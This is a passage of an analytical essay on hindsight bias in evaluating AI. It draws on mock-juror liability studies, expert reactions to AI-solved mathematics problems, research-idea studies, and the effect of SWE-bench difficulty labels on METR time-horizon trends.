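The argument from higher stakes is the least convincing. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which neither rewards for unbiased answers nor appeals to try harder worked. Fuller evidence may help more, especially if experts explain what was normal practice at the time. But participants in the flood experiment heard six witnesses and arguments from both sides, and the shift was still large. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that nobody knew the effect of deliberation. They added that most lawsuits settle out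 of court, so individual lawyers and clients often decide what a case is worth without a jury.

Peters also points out that other biases favour defendants. For example, jurors may distrust the motives of people who sue. If this distrust cancels out hindsight bias, removing hindsight bias alone would make verdicts less accurate. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, likewise rejected the railway study as a case for changing the law.

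Gordon suspects the bias is stronger outside the laboratory, because people there have reputations to protect and official reviews tend to follow surprising and harmful events, which seem to produce the largest effects. Neither side can settle this disagreement with vignettes, which may not closely resemble real decisions, a problem Berthet identifies as a gap in the research on professionals. An evaluator who reviews an AI failure alone, with no opposing lawyer and no duty to deliberate, lacks most of the protections Peters lists.

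### When an AI system took part in the decision

Medicine provides the closest experiments on blame and AI, because doctors already use AI systems to read scans and choose treatments. Hindsight bias also affects medical experts. In a 1988 study that Peters describes, physicians and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for real cases. Among those who didn't know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but had to answer as if they didn't.

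Judgements about scans are especially prone to this problem. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues studied how an AI system's findings affect judgements of radiologists' liability. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow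 lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that participants were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the AI had agreed with the radiologist than if it had disagreed. Telling participants the AI's error rates also reduced the blame.

Every participant in this experiment knew that the radiologist had missed something and that the patient had suffered, so the results can't show how much that knowledge increased the blame. Jurors are right to take an AI's warning into account because, unlike the outcome, the radiologist could have used it at the time.

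The weight the warning deserves depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, 2% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of these but also 10% of healthy scans. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 18 with a bleed and 98 without one, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will be right about 84% of the time. Jurors, who know that this patient did have a bleed, may see only a correct warning that the radiologist ignored. Disclosing the error rates reduced the blame, perhaps because it reminded jurors of the false alarms.

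The team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, had 282 participants and varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors decided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Because the harm was the same in both versions, this shows that jurors who know about an injury still pay attention to conduct. But again, all the jurors knew about the injury.

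In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

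In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Physician's response to the AI | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
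| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In every group, participants blamed the physician most for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. Among the US public, the gap in blame between accepting and rejecting this advice shrank from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second. Attitudes to medical AI may have changed between the experiments, but the wording of the question also differed slightly.

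Neither experiment varied whether participants knew the outcome. Tacconelli and colleagues say they held the harm constant, which makes sense because a malpractice case requires an injury. But the harm may have affected some versions more than others. When a physician rejects the AI's advice and the patient suffers, the advice looks right in retrospect. Tobia and colleagues describe the physician in those versions as having rejected "correct AI advice", although nothing in the story made it correct until the patient was harmed.

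Researchers could test whether hindsight produced the preference for accepting the AI's advice by giving each of the four versions to a second group of participants, without the last paragraph, which reveals the outcome. If this group rated all four decisions equally, the preference would be a product of hindsight, whereas if its ratings matched those in the table, hindsight would have played no part.

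## Do people underrate the difficulty and novelty of solutions that an AI has found?

People may sometimes underrate the difficulty and novelty of AI solutions, but the evidence is indirect. In 2026, mathematicians called some AI solutions easier than expected and others worthy of the field's highest honour, but neither reaction measures hindsight bias. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see or not see the AI's solution, then compare their judgements. The closest experiments instead vary whether people know that an AI wrote what they are reading.

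### Seeing the answer and knowing that an AI wrote it

Suppose reviewers who see only a problem expect a specialist to need 100 hours. Reviewers who also read a solution credited to a mathematician estimate 60 hours, and those who read the same solution credited to an AI estimate 45. Hindsight lowers the estimate by 40 hours, and the AI label lowers it by another 15. Anyone who compares only the first and last groups will find a 55-hour drop and may wrongly attribute all of it to hindsight.

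*The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured how labels affect judgements of literary style. Participants read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, and chose the one that better matched a given style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI's share by 13.7 percentage points. Participants read both passages in every condition, so seeing the answer can't explain the shift. Part of it may be due to fame, because the labels named the French writer Queneau as well as GPT-4.

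People don't always rate AI work lower than human work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave similar scores, around 3.5, to research proposals by three AI systems and one person. The AI reviewers favored the AI proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them an average of 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 showed almost the same gap. Replacing human reviewers with AI ones to avoid a possible bias against AI work could therefore introduce a bias in its favor.

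In *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?*, Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz (2024) had 199 people rate creative work by humans and AI systems, and the AI work generally scored higher. Raters who detected AI involvement in a text gave it lower scores on one criterion. But the study didn't control who detected it, and AI involvement may simply be easier to recognise in weaker texts.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators may mistake the polish of AI-generated ideas for quality, which would raise their ratings. Clear writing could still make a problem look easier, as predicted earlier, because a reviewer can think a solution is excellent and also think that anybody could have found it. A high rating for quality therefore doesn't show that the reviewer has judged the difficulty correctly.

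### Four mathematical results

Mathematicians often leave some record of how they regarded a problem before anyone solved it. The records for four well-known AI results differ a good deal:

| Problem | Before the solution | After the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | Open, with no reported estimate of difficulty | Tao warned that a problem's age shows little about its difficulty |
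| Erdős problem 1196 (spring 2026) | Specialists had tried it and got stuck | Tao thought it was perhaps easier than expected |
| Unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | Most mathematicians believed it was true | Experts called the disproof impressive |
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | Notorious for most of a century | Tao called the counterexample quick to check but hard to find |

Erdős Problem 728 is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof, and another AI tool translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao accepted that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously". He cautioned that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied.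 So when a problem has stayed open for 50 years, the most likely reason may be that hardly anyone has tried it.

Tao's caution rests on how much work people had done on such problems. It would have been equally reasonable the day before the solution appeared, so it isn't a sign of hindsight bias. Without an earlier estimate for problem 728, we can't tell whether opinions of it changed.

**Problem 1196**, the one Liam Price gave to GPT-5.4 Pro, had clearly been attempted before. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved a related conjecture by Erdős in his doctoral thesis. Scientific American reports that he then tried this one and got stuck. After the AI's solution, Tao said that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and suggested there had been "some kind of mental block".

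Tao's explanation is a good reason to lower an estimate of difficulty, because failures that share a cause are weak evidence. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be hard, with a 2% chance of success per serious attempt, or moderate, with a 20% chance. Ten independent failures raise the probability that it is hard from 50% to about 88%. But if all ten people began with the same wrong move, their failures count for little more than one, and a single failure raises the probability only to 55%. Someone who learns that everybody made the same first move should therefore reconsider how hard the problem was.

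But this reasoning applies only to people who were free to choose another first move. If specialists' training makes one first move seem natural, ten more specialists would probably have started the same way and left the problem unsolved. So anyone asking how difficult a solution was to find has to specify for whom.

Lichtman, by contrast, called the solution a "Book Proof", Physics World reports, after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. This is high praise for the proof's elegance, but it doesn't show how hard he thought the problem was. Lichtman also said that the AI's original text was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. Later readers, who see only the short version, have even less idea than Lichtman of what it took to produce it.

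Lichtman also said he had sensed since graduate school that these problems had something in common, and that the new method confirmed it. He may well have had this intuition, but people in Fischhoff's study of President Nixon's trips remembered being more confident than they had been, so only a note written at the time could settle whether he did.

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and nine in a square grid give 12. Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* explains that Erdős found a spacing of the grid that gives slightly more pairs for large *n*. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs grows no faster than a multiple of *n* to the power 1 + ε. Most mathematicians who worked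 on the conjecture tried to prove it.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing a higher-dimensional lattice and projecting it onto the plane. The construction's ε was only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero was enough. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised ε to 0.014.

Experts who had read the proof did not play it down. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto calling it "definitely an intimidating construction". Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Gowers also tried to set aside the effect of the AI label by imagining a human author. But both comments come from a companion paper that OpenAI released with the result, so they aren't a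 random sample of opinion.

Devlin's own account is a better candidate for hindsight bias. He praises the result, but says it was crucial that the AI worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and put considerable effort into known approaches. He may be right on both counts, but assuming that Erdős was wrong is useful advice only to someone who already knows that he was. Before May 2026, a mathematician with a year to spend had to choose between trying to prove the conjecture and trying to disprove it, and most available opinion favoured a proof.

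The follow-up work shows how much easier it is to use a method than to find one. Within days, researchers solved other important problems with related techniques. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, disproved a version of another long-standing conjecture. These researchers were just as capable in April, but they didn't yet have the idea.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can always undo such a map if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao noted that the counterexample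 is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

To check a counterexample, an evaluator computes the determinant and then shows that two different inputs give the same output. A search for one would have to consider 3¹⁰⁵ maps, or about 10⁵⁰, even if it were limited to maps in three variables with degree at most four and every coefficient −1, 0 or 1. (These limits are only an illustration and don't describe the actual counterexample.) In this case an evaluator can estimate the number of alternatives without having seen anybody's failed attempts.

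The Jacobian result is evidence that short, easily checked answers don't always look easy to find, because Tao had the answer in front of him and still judged that finding it was hard. But he compared it with a brute-force search, which no specialist would use. The size of the search space doesn't show how long a person with a good idea would have needed.

### Were some of these problems easy all along?

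Experts who call a solved problem easy may be right. The main alternative explanation to hindsight bias is that many "open" problems had attracted little work or already had a solution that nobody had noticed. There is plenty of evidence of this for Erdős problems.

In December 2025, Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto announced that an AI had solved Erdős problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

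A team led by Google DeepMind made a more systematic count by having Gemini go through 700 problems marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team removed 13 problems from the list, four because it solved them and nine because it found forgotten solutions.

Before he saw a solution, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too straightforward to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published answer. His judgement was correct, though he described it to a reporter only afterwards.

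Selection produces the same impression, because an AI system that tries many problems will tend to solve the ones that were easier than their reputation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Suppose that all 4,000 had the same reputation but 400 were actually easy, and that the model solved 57% of the easy ones and 4% of the others. It would solve 228 easy problems and 144 hard ones, for a total of 372. About 61% of the solved problems would be easy, compared with 10% of the whole list.

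Those success rates are invented, but the point applies generally. Mathematicians could look through the solved problems, conclude that most were easier than people had thought, and be entirely right, without any hindsight bias. They would go wrong only if they concluded that the other 3,628 problems, or the 144 hard ones, were also easy.

A reputation for difficulty can also keep a problem unsolved. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made problems sound easier than they were. People may react similarly. If specialists avoid a problem because they have heard that it is hopeless, it may stay unsolved for some time even if it is easier than expected.

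Some problems remain unsolved because nobody has put them to a capable AI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. Other models then solved at least one of them, the existence of nonsofic groups, through ordinary chat interfaces. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concluded that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Giving the bare problem to a second solver tests its difficulty better than asking someone who has read the solution how hard it was, because the solver has to find the solution. But people chose which problems to retry after learning that Astra had solved them, and that knowledge is a valuable hint about where to spend effort.

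Neglect and hindsight bias can both play a part, and their importance varies from problem to problem. Neglect is a good explanation for many of the minor Erdős problems, but a poor one for problem 1196, which specialists had tried and failed to solve, and for the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, which were famous.

### Reactions to the October release

Mathematicians and others recorded many opinions within days of the October release. The website Proofs and Prompts invited short comments from mathematicians. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one of the results, the "quasi-Riemann" theorem, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in two of the proofs, applied to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’,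 ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said that for a human it would have been "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

Xiaolei Wu wrote that some people were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were "actually not so important". This account is second-hand, and it concerns importance rather than difficulty. Still, evaluators should look out for this kind of revision, since a problem that specialists had listed among the major ones in their field in September can hardly have become minor in October because somebody solved it.

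Wu commented on one result, the failure of the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, "not so surprising, perhaps, but how?" It is easy to confuse expecting a result with knowing how to prove it. A conjecture is either true or false, and a specialist may have leaned towards the right answer for years. Someone who correctly says "I always thought that was false" has not shown that they could have found the proof, or even that the proof was easy.

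These reactions are weak evidence about whether hindsight bias occurs, because most people wrote them before studying the solutions. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had not yet looked at any of the proofs in detail and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. The writers knew that an AI had solved the problems, but often not how. If solutions look easy only after people have absorbed them, the initial astonishment could fade without anyone noticing. The same mathematicians' opinions a year later would be more informative, especially since their first reactions are on record for comparison.

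Readers also have little chance to see how the model searched for a solution. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, readers get a finished proof and no account of the failed attempts.

A related error is to feel in hindsight that AI's progress was predictable. People can catch it by checking what well-informed people wrote at the time. In February 2026, Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". The unit distance result came three months later, and in October Wu recalled having expected such a day to come about a year later than it did. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

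### A ranking that a solution cannot change

Experts could judge today how significant the solved problems were, but they have already seen the solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

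The measure resists hindsight because mathematicians wrote most of those papers without knowing the solution. Reading a proof may lower a specialist's opinion of a problem, but it can't change the references in a paper published in 2015. In effect, the old papers serve as a large foresight group.

The count must include only mentions made before the solution appeared. Otherwise, every paper about an AI's proof would add a mention and make the problem look more important than it used to, which is an error in the opposite direction. Hindsight could also bias decisions about which problems belong on the list and whether two differently worded questions are the same problem.

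A more basic limit is that mentions measure attention, not difficulty. Mathematicians cite the Riemann hypothesis constantly because many theorems assume it, but they may rarely mention a harder question that has no known consequences. So we can't infer from djbinder's figures how long people would have needed to solve any of the 32 problems. The figures do make it unlikely that most of the problems stayed open through neglect, since a much-discussed problem has usually attracted some serious attempts. The simplest explanation for the sudden jump is that the solvers improved. If the problems had always been easy, mathematicians, who had discussed them for years, would probably have resolved far more.

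The ranking also gives little support to the claim, often used to play down AI results, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, with 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%).

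ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using a statistical model to combine language models' comparisons of two problems at a time. A problem keeps its original rank after it is resolved, so later opinions can't change it. But the edition is dated October 6, the same day as OpenAI's release, and the date alone doesn't prove that the models made every comparison before the solutions were public. The criteria also include fame and practical impact, so this list, too, is a weak measure of difficulty.

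The most useful records of difficulty are estimates of time. The research group Epoch AI maintains a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports estimates of how long people working full time would need for a chance of solving each one, ranging from one to four weeks up to three to ten years. If an AI solves one of these problems, a new group of mathematicians could read the solution and estimate the time again, and the difference between the two estimates would be a hindsight shift. Either estimate could be inaccurate. In the puzzle study by Loewenstein and colleagues, people without the solution also guessed too low.

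Novelty is harder to record in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that nobody can know which of the problems need new theory until they study the solutions. It also describes even the most impressive AI results so far as applications of known techniques. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, said of the unit distance proof that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both statements can be true. A reviewer can tell by reading a proof whether it uses known techniques, but has to make a counterfactual judgement, as a patent examiner does, about whether anyone else would have combined them.

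### Research ideas before and after the results

Most mathematical proofs are right or wrong, but a research idea can look excellent and then fail. Studies of AI-generated ideas can therefore compare what people thought beforehand with how the ideas turned out.

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared ideas from an AI with ideas from experts, in a study involving more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but less feasible, and often disagreed about novelty. So these experts did not underrate the novelty of the AI's ideas relative to people's ideas. But they were rating proposals that nobody had tried, so they could not have known which would work.

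In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out both the AI's ideas and the human ones, and reviewers' scores then fell further for the AI's. The first ratings seem to have been too generous to ideas that sounded good. Hindsight bias against AI is a less likely explanation, because reviewers saw results for both groups, and a general tendency to find things obvious afterwards should have affected both. Outcome bias may have contributed, if reviewers thought an idea less original because it had performed badly.

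Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tried to replace reviewers' opinions with later events. Jiang had a language model generate 200 research ideas, half of them with the help of papers published before June 2023 and half without. A program then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. Each matching paper received a score:

Impact = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if a leading conference published it, otherwise 0)

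Each idea received the impact score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas for novelty. Among the ideas generated with the help of earlier papers, those with higher novelty ratings tended to have lower impact scores (a correlation of −0.29). Among the other ideas, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that people misjudge novelty, because the judge was a language model. The scoring also makes a negative correlation likely. An idea so original that nobody pursued it within 30 months gets zero, as Jiang acknowledges. And the model that generated the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months into the period treated as the future, so some of its successful predictions may have come from that data.

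The judge, Qwen3-32B, may have had a similar advantage, since it came out in 2025 and could have been trained on some of the later papers. If an idea from 2023 resembles a paper that became well known in 2024, a judge trained on that paper could rate the idea as unoriginal because it turned out to be right. This would be a form of hindsight bias in an AI evaluator, and it would produce the correlation that Jiang found. Rerunning the ratings with a judge that has no training data from after June 2023 would show whether this was the cause.

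Experts can find it hard to predict research results they don't already know. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 NLP researchers pairs of published ideas, 45 pairs in all, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system that the team had trained on the outcomes of earlier studies was right 64.4% of the time on the same pairs and 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585, which the experts did not attempt.

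With only 45 pairs, the experts' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the team had deliberately picked a challenging set. There was also little consensus among the experts. They agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if five people had answered by tossing coins.

The same pairs could provide a direct test of hindsight bias. A second group of researchers could read which idea won each comparison and then estimate what share of their colleagues had predicted it. If they estimated 70%, they would be overestimating how foreseeable the results were by more than 20 points, based on the first group's actual predictions.

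## Can it distort capability evaluations and estimates of danger?

Hindsight can change how hard people think a test was, or how much they think an AI system added to what a person could have done alone, though it can't change whether the system's program passes the test. People often make these counterfactual judgements with the answer in front of them. In at least one widely used benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), everyone who judged the difficulty had seen the solution.

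### Difficulty labels made with the fix in view

SWE-bench tests AI systems on real issues, which are bug reports or requests that people posted about 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check whether the edit works. Programmers solved all of these issues long ago, so the benchmark's makers also have a reference fix for each one.

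OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task separately. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. At the time, OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help decide whether a model posed a "Medium" risk of acting autonomously, so the results mattered for safety as well as for comparing products.

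The developers also sorted the tasks by the time an experienced engineer would need:

| Expected time | OpenAI's example | Tasks in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding assertions to a function | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that takes a bit of thought | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 42 |
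| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that takes a lot of research, with more than 100 lines changed | 3 |

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* show that the developers could consult the reference fix while answering the question about time. They had to open this fix, the programmer's original solution, and familiarise themselves with it before reading the issue. The form then showed it again, under the name "Gold Patch", along with the tests, and the question about time came after that.

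All the developers were therefore effectively a hindsight group, with no foresight group for comparison. OpenAI had a good reason to show them the fix, because their main job was to decide whether the tests were fair to other correct solutions, which is a judgement about correctness. The difficulty question came at the end of the same form, so they answered it with the same information.

The examples may have added to the problem, because most of them describe the size of the finished change, and a one-line fix can take a day to find. The question did ask for the time needed to understand the issue and arrive at a solution as well as to write the code, but a developer who could see that the fix was one line long may have found it hard to imagine how long it would take to find.

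### METR's seven attempts

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, checked some of the labels by having people attempt the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports seven attempts on six tasks. The four tasks labeled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, labeled "1 to 4 hours", took between two and three hours.

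To compare the labels with these times, Kwa and colleagues turned each label into a single number using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by large factors. They treated "under 15 minutes" as a range from 1 to 15 minutes, which gave 3.9 minutes. The four measured times have a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. However, no developer gave 3.9 minutes as an estimate, and the measured times were typically a little over twice the 15-minute limit.

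Four tasks are also far too few to show how large the error is. If the logarithms of such times follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the typical time runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. The label could be right for most of the 196 tasks that have it.

Even if the labels are too short, hindsight bias may not be the reason. The developers had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the project's code, and Epoch AI also describes the labels as assuming familiarity with the codebase. METR's participants had no such preparation. In a separate experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. A factor of eight is within that range, so unfamiliarity could explain the whole gap.

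It could also explain why the longer tasks came out about right. If a newcomer needed an extra 29 minutes to find their way around the code, whatever the task, a 3.9-minute task would take 33 minutes, more than eight times as long, but a 120-minute task would take 149 minutes, only a quarter longer. The measured average for the two longer tasks was 132 minutes.

Random error would have a similar effect. If developers sometimes guess too low and sometimes too high, the shortest category will include many tasks they underestimated, and those tasks will take longer than their label suggests even if the guesses are right on average. People can also underestimate a problem's difficulty without seeing the answer, as the students without the solution did in the puzzle study by Loewenstein and colleagues.

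Researchers could separate hindsight from these other causes by giving the same issues to two new groups of developers and showing the fix to only one group. Both groups would estimate how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, so familiarity couldn't explain a difference between their estimates. Researchers could then time engineers with that much experience of the code to see which group was closer.

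### How a wrong label changes the time horizon

Difficulty labels matter most when evaluators use them to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimate it with a logistic curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI system's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, the system would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

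Now suppose every label is half the true time. The AI systems succeed and fail on the same tasks as before, but the tasks on which they succeed 50% of the time now have labels half as long. Three models with true horizons of 60, 120 and 240 minutes would seem to have horizons of 30, 60 and 120. The horizon still doubles from one model to the next, so the doubling time, which forecasters use to predict future models, is unchanged.

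The result is different if only the easy tasks have labels that are too short. Suppose an older model has a true horizon of 32.9 minutes and a model released 14 months later has one of 131.6 minutes, the two typical times METR measured. The true horizon has grown fourfold, so it has doubled every seven months. Measured by the labels, the horizon would have grown from 3.9 to 120 minutes, nearly five doublings, or one every 2.8 months. The actual calculation fits a curve to all the tasks, so this example shows the direction of the error but not its size.

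Kwa and colleagues did find a steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified. There the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The gap between the two sets of tasks was largest for the weaker models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
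| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the time horizon grows about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the short time labels on easy tasks may explain the difference, and the pattern in the table is consistent with that.

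However, the top two figures for SWE-bench Verified are extrapolated below 3.9 minutes, the shortest time assigned to any task, so small changes in the method could move them a lot. The tasks also differ in kind, and OpenAI warned that models had probably seen some of the public SWE-bench projects during training, which could have helped newer models more. Errors in the time labels may explain part of the steeper trend, and hindsight may explain part of those errors, but there is no reliable estimate of either contribution.

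### Long tasks could have the opposite effect

METR's main time horizons are less exposed to this problem because they are based mostly on how long people actually spent on the tasks. In the 2025 paper, 148 of the 169 tasks had times from people who had attempted them, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21.

For the longest tasks, though, most human completion times are now estimated rather than measured. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls such figures "guesstimated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*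 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

METR has since added harder tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR estimates that some of these would take people far longer than the tasks in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

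If the people who estimate these times wrote the tasks or have read the solutions, they may set the times too low. This would affect the newest models most, because only they complete many long tasks, and it would make progress look slower than it is. If the times for long tasks were half what they should be, a model with a 16-hour horizon would seem to have an 8-hour one. The difference is one doubling, or about 131 days of progress at the rate METR estimated in January for models released since 2023. So the same bias could exaggerate progress on SWE-bench Verified and understate it on METR's longest tasks.

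The choice of tasks can matter as much. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reanalysed METR's data to see how errors in human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The logistic curve predicts this for an error that affects all tasks alike. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger participants on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Hindsight bias that affected only the estimated times could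 also change it, because those are mostly for long tasks.

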